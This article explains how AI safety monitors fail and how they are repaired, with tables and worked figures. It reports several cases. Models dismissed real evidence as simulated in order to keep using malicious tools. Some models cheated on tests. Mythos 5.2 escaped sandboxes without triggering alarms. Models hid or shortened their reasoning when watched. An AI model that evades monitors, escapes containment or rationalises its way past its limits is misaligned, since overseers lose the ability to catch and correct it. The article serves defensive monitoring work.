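This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that one blunt line stopped the PyPI upload every time. Position may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic put its line in the most recent tool output, while the clarifications were in a summary that the model worked from for many turns. The summary also still contained statements that suggested the opposite.

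Järviniemi and colleagues also provide evidence that the errors were biased, not just careless. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Careless reasoning should sometimes err towards "real", but every clearly invalid argument they observed favoured "simulated", the conclusion that would let the model continue its task.

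### How far to trust the reruns

Anthropic says its edits and simulated tool replies can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, so a model may respond to them unusually. It also used language models to grade the results and couldn't check every grade by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other. The drop from 69% to 23% for Opus 4.7 is therefore more reliable than the 69% itself.

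Partial resampling is a bigger problem. A rerun that starts halfway through contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, and the model may continue it. To avoid this, Anthropic also built simulated exercises that started from the beginning and had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

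But in every harmful run, the model had described some or all of its surroundings as fake, and this time it was right. The full simulations therefore can't show whether a model would discount evidence that its environment is real. The partial reruns keep the real evidence but also keep the momentum, so neither experiment alone can answer the question.

Anthropic's findings about what Mythos 5 "really" believed are weaker still. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into English. For 19% of the 234 actions where the model wrote that the environment was simulated, the tool's output showed signs that the model thought it was real. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent things. The diagnosis of a scoring failure doesn't depend on this result, because the model had the evidence and gave it too little weight whether it was mistaken or rationalizing.

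Outside review has been limited so far. Anthropic was investigating its own models, and the British researchers, who were studying an incident in their own tests, worked closely with Anthropic and exchanged findings with it. METR has a broader mandate. By September 9 it had signed an agreement to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with access to other transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. By mid-November METR had apparently not published any findings on these incidents.

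### The case for still blaming the misconfiguration

The September report didn't clear the people who set up the exercises. Anthropic still calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" and says the incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended, so the error meets the usual test for a cause. Closing the connection would have prevented the incidents with every model, however badly it reasoned.

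The false statement about internet access also gave the models a good reason to doubt their evidence at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the statement makes a model 99% sure it is in a simulation, and that a genuine certificate is ten times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. One such clue raises the chance of a real internet from 1% to about 9%. A second independent clue raises it to 50%, and a third to 91%. The actual clues aren't fully independent, because a complete replica of the internet would explain them all. Still, a model can reasonably dismiss the first clue but not dozens, and even a 9% chance that the internet is real is too high to risk using malicious software.

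Other parts of the set-up pushed the models in the same direction. The research model had lost its target and had no approved way to give up. When Anthropic edited its instructions to let it end the task without penalty, it did so in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it.

The British incident is the main reason not to blame configuration errors alone. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately turned on internet access, and Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. This behaviour therefore requires an open connection but not a configuration error. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves,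 and treats the model's failings as a further contributing cause.

Part of the trouble with Mythos 5 probably comes from its training. Anthropic trained two versions, one with a few tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't succeed and one without them. It released the version without those tasks, which its employees found more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

Anthropic has since asked its testing partners to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". When someone left the connection open, the claim became false and gave the models a reason to treat everything they reached as fake, whereas the instruction would still have applied.

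## Choosing a repair and testing it

Once a team knows why its component missed a harm, it can rule out most of the possible repairs.

| Diagnosis | Repairs to consider | Evidence that the repair worked |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring failure: threshold too high | Lower the threshold | The component catches similar harms, and false alarms stay within the limit |
| Scoring failure: harm ranked among innocent items | Better training data or a stronger judge | New versions of the missed request score above nearly all innocent items |
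| Scoring failure: policy left the harm out | A clearer policy, with retraining if the judge needs it | Judges who haven't seen the case apply the policy as intended |
| Blind spot | A wider view, memory across sessions, identity checks, a check where the harm becomes visible, or limits that apply whatever the score | The component separates harms from innocent cases that used to look the same, or the limit stops the harm |
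| Coverage failure | Send the missing traffic through the component, plant test items, and count traffic scored against traffic served | Every planted item triggers an alarm, and the two counts match |
| Response failure | More staff, paging rules, and authority to stop a run | In a drill, someone stops the run in time |

If a miss has several causes, fixing coverage and response first usually makes sense, because a better judge can't help with traffic it never receives or alarms that nobody reads.

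### Clearer policies and stronger judges

A new threshold is the quickest repair, but it works only while the company can tolerate the extra false alarms. If the problem is in the policy, the company has to rewrite it before collecting more training data, because otherwise the new data will contain the same mistakes.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier whose policy pairs every harm to block with legitimate uses of the same topic to allow, such as journalism, victim support or defensive security work. The developers finalize the policy before they generate any training examples. The chatbot company could repair its fake-review gap this way, by banning reviews from invented customers while allowing a restaurant owner to ask for help answering real ones. But if the company also draws its test cases from the policy, the test won't reveal any other harms the policy left out.

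A stronger judge usually costs more, so companies often use it only on messages that a cheap judge flags. Suppose the cheap judge costs 1 unit per message, the strong one costs 20, and the cheap one flags 5% of messages. The average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units per message instead of 20. But the pair can't catch harmful messages that the cheap judge misses. If the cheap judge flags 90% of harmful messages and the strong judge catches 95% of those, the pair's recall is 85.5%.

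*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds. The low-compute judge decides alone when its score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a language model decides the cases in between. Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model, which uses more compute.

### Judging a reply together with its conversation

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which judges each reply together with its prompt, began as a repair for a blind spot. Cunningham and colleagues spent most of their effort on reducing the computation this requires. They counted a vulnerability as serious if one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

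| System | Compute cost (old system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier reads both and sends about 10% of traffic to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| A probe reads everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

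The probe is a simple formula applied to activations that the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a classifier also scores it, and the final score is a weighted average of the two scores.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% as much compute as running the model, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers. This roughly matches the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

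The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from an earlier study of the original system, but the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues puts that system's rate at 0.073%. From 0.073%, the drop is only about a third.

Hired attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the old rate, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none in the final system. The combined results for the three systems that read prompt and reply together are stronger evidence that the redesign helped, with 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. This is not a controlled comparison, because the protected models, the test questions and the attackers' rewards also changed.

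### Finding harm that appears only in aggregate

Reading a prompt with its reply doesn't help detect a phishing kit built over several sessions. For harms like this, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each interaction and a second step analyses an account's summaries together. Anthropic applies this to possible hacking and to computer use, in which Claude operates a computer for the user. It says the method helps to find automated influence operations and other misuse that may look like a violation only when interactions are viewed together.

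Summarizing each session can greatly reduce how much a judge has to read. An account with 400 sessions of 2,000 words each contains 800,000 words, but 50-word summaries of those sessions total 20,000.

The summaries can also create a new blind spot. For example, the summary "helped build a web form" omits that the form emails what people type to an outside address. The company can tell the summarizer which details to keep and let the judge open the original session when a summary looks suspicious. Anthropic hasn't said how many harms its summaries miss, so a team that copies the method needs to measure this for itself.

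Anthropic lists hierarchical summarization under continuing investigation, separately from the classifiers that act during a conversation. Summarization suits responses such as warning or banning an account, but by then the user may already have the finished kit.

### Evidence outside the transcript

Sometimes no amount of conversation history is enough, and the company needs outside facts, such as a bank's confirmation that it hired a user. Identity checks can supply these facts, but they exclude honest people who can't or won't prove who they are.

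A check can also go where the harm becomes visible. A copy of a bank's login page becomes much more suspicious when someone publishes it at an address that doesn't belong to the bank, so a tool that publishes web pages is a good place to check. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, describes a model that kept trying to cheat on a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. The alert was based on what happened to AISI's systems, so it didn't depend on anyone judging the model's intentions.

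Another option is to get more evidence from the monitored model. Guan and colleagues found that a monitor did better when they asked the model follow-up questions and showed the monitor the model's reasoning about them. They also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could be as capable as a larger one reasoning briefly, and easier to monitor, though it used more compute overall.

Limits on what a system may do don't need a judge. An agent with no route to the internet can't attack a stranger's server, however innocent its transcript looks, but it also can't look up documentation or install software. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies tightened containment quickly after the breakouts in the summer of 2026, but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't improved as quickly. The Hugging Face breach supports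 this concern. The agents there got around a limit of this kind, so limits need testing like any other safety component.

Some limits still depend on a score. Before releasing computer use, Anthropic added an option to switch the tool off for accounts that show signs of misuse. This reduces the harm from accounts that Anthropic's detectors catch, but not from those they miss.

### Planted test items and people who can stop a run

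A planted test item is a message so plainly harmful that any working component must flag it. The team sends one along every route to the model, and an alarm sounds if the expected flag doesn't arrive. Daily tests would probably have exposed the gap in Anthropic's contractor traffic within a day instead of eleven months. Putting the harmful text at the end of a long conversation also tests whether the system cuts off part of the input.

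Planted items test only the routes someone remembered to include. To find the others, the team can continuously compare the amount of traffic scored with the amount served. It should break the counts down by product and customer type, because all of a small product's traffic can skip the component without changing the total much.

Response failures often happen because staff don't have enough time. If a component raises 300 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 50 hours, which is more than six people can do in eight-hour shifts. The company can hire more reviewers, group duplicate alerts, or reserve urgent pages for the most serious alerts.

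A paging rule should name the person who receives the alert, how soon they must answer, and who is next if they don't. That person also needs permission to stop a run without consulting a manager. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts goes further by making a pause the default. The company can test this by holding an unannounced drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long the run takes to stop.

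### What a wider view costs

To connect the sessions in the phishing case, the chatbot company has to store every user's sessions, though nearly all users are innocent. A data leak would then expose months of conversations, and investigators might read about someone's illness or divorce. The company can store summaries, delete them after a fixed time and let reviewers open the full text only after a flag. Anthropic has a tool that groups conversations into broad topics, so it can analyse traffic less intrusively. But each protection again limits what the company can see. If it deletes records after 30 days, the filter can't connect the parts of a kit that someone builds over 60 days.

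Reading more also takes longer. A filter that reads one message can finish before the chatbot replies, while one that searches an account's history may have to run afterwards. By then it can close the account but can't take back the answer.

False-positive rates also become harder to compare, because the item being scored changes. Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of innocent messages and an innocent user sends 500 messages in a month. If the errors are independent, the filter flags that user at least once that month with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. An account-level monitor that flags 1% of innocent accounts has a false-positive rate ten times as high but flags far fewer innocent users.

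The last drawback is that the evidence is harder to find. If the filter receives all 400 of an account's sessions, the three that make up the phishing kit are less than 1% of its input. The filter now receives the evidence, so a miss that used to be a blind spot may become a scoring failure. This is still progress, because a better judge can now help, but recall may not improve until the company gets one.

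### Keeping the monitor independent

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one leading AI agent monitors another. The monitor may be a copy of the model it watches. This is practical because the copy is as capable as the original, and self-assessment takes little extra compute.

The main argument against this is O'Shei's objection to self-assessment, that whatever misled the agent may also mislead its monitor. *CT0* (2026), which describes an AI system for cybersecurity, contains a small example. When asked whether a reply it had just written was a refusal, the model missed 48.9% of refusals. A fast classifier in the same system classified 96.5% of the 600 replies correctly. Sending only the borderline replies to the model for a second opinion lowered accuracy to 82.3%. Recognizing a refusal is a different task from recognizing harm,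 though, and a more capable model might judge itself better.

The agent's account can also mislead a separate model, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitor. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research in which monitoring could fail when the agent's reasoning was the main clue that something was wrong.

Two monitors can also make different mistakes even if one of them depends heavily on the monitored model. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ uses that model's activations, yet on attempted attacks its scores agreed less with an outside classifier's scores than two outside classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one outside classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two outside classifiers.

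A company choosing a pair of monitors therefore needs to know how often both miss the same harm. Suppose each misses 20% of harms. If their misses are independent, both miss 4%. If three-quarters of each monitor's misses are shared, both miss 15%, and the second monitor adds little. The company can measure this overlap on known attacks, but it also needs a monitor outside the model's control in case the model tries to hide something from all the others.

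### Testing the repair on new incidents

Rerunning the misses that prompted a repair shows only whether the repair works on those cases. Before starting work, the team should set aside some incidents that nobody will use for training, rewriting the policy or choosing the threshold. It should keep all of each attacker's attempts on the same side of the split, since they may be near-copies.

A model's score can change a great deal on unseen data. Mishra and colleagues, who built the eight-turn sessions with innocent twins, tested Llama Guard 3 on software-written conversations and then on conversations between people and chatbots. Its score for ranking harmful sessions above innocent ones fell from about 1.0 on the first set to 0.695 on the second, where 0.5 is chance. Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. The harmful and innocent conversations in the second set came from different collections, so even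 that high score may partly reflect differences in style.

Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If recall rises from 40% to 60% on 50 unseen harms, the 95% range for the improvement is roughly 1 to 39 points. With 200 harms, it is roughly 10 to 30 points. Both ranges treat the two runs as separate samples.

The company also has to set the old and new versions to the same false-positive rate before it compares them. It can best measure that rate on live traffic, with the new version recording its decisions but not acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system this way for a month.

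But a single overall rate can hide a problem. Their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the outside classifiers did, even though the probe and the classifiers had the same refusal rate on a public collection of conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* measures errors separately on short inputs, long inputs, and innocent prompts that resemble attacks. Separate figures for long inputs are especially useful after a company gives a judge more material to evaluate, because nearly all of its inputs become longer.

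Next, the team collects new misses from the repaired component and repeats the stronger-judge and wider-view tests on them. Suppose the chatbot company has just given its filter the account's history.

| Result on the new misses | What to do next |
|---|---|
| A stronger judge catches many of them | The evidence is arriving, so improve the judge |
| More information still helps a lot | Check whether the selection step leaves out relevant sessions, or widen the view further |
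| Neither helps | Recheck the labels, then consider a limit or a check elsewhere |

A team also needs to check that the component still catches the harms it caught before the repair.

AISI's work on models that cheat in tests includes a modest example of verification. AISI revised a monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats the monitor's count of cheating cases as a minimum. The estimate of missed cases may be too low, because cheating that people can find by hand is probably easier to detect than the rest.

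Finally, someone should attack the repaired version. Paid attackers found no single method that worked on every question against Anthropic's two-classifier system, but experts outside the paid programme found methods that worked across many questions, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

### When the monitored model changes

A correct diagnosis can go out of date. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, AISI had results from its own tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that make models monitorable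 are weakening, some faster than they expected.

A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning gets evidence of a plan only if the agent writes it down, and agents may be able to make a growing range of plans without doing so.

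Newer models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave them explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

AISI also tested a monitor that read only agents' actions. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

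These results don't establish whether the actions now contain too little evidence or the monitor fails to recognize it. Newer models may have found short escapes that look like ordinary work, which could create a blind spot. Or the monitor may be too weak to detect an escape that a better judge would catch. Giving a stronger judge the same records of actions, along with records from innocent runs, would help distinguish between these explanations.

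Further changes are likely. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better initial training and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

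A team should record which model each diagnosis applies to and repeat the tests when that model changes. The new model has to attempt the same tasks in a safe copy of the environment, so that the monitor gets the input it would get in practice. Replaying old transcripts isn't enough, because they contain the old model's reasoning. If the old model wrote "I'll use the leaked password" and the new one uses it without comment, the monitor will pass the test on the saved transcript but miss the new model's use of the password.

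The new model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Before relying on test results, teams should compare the amount of reasoning in their tests with the amount in real use.

Early warning of these changes would help the people who maintain monitors. Redwood Research proposes that AI companies work with outside evaluators on verified reports about "opaque serial depth", which is roughly how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything readable. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, so maintainers could learn that reasoning was becoming less dependable evidence before a monitor started to miss harms.
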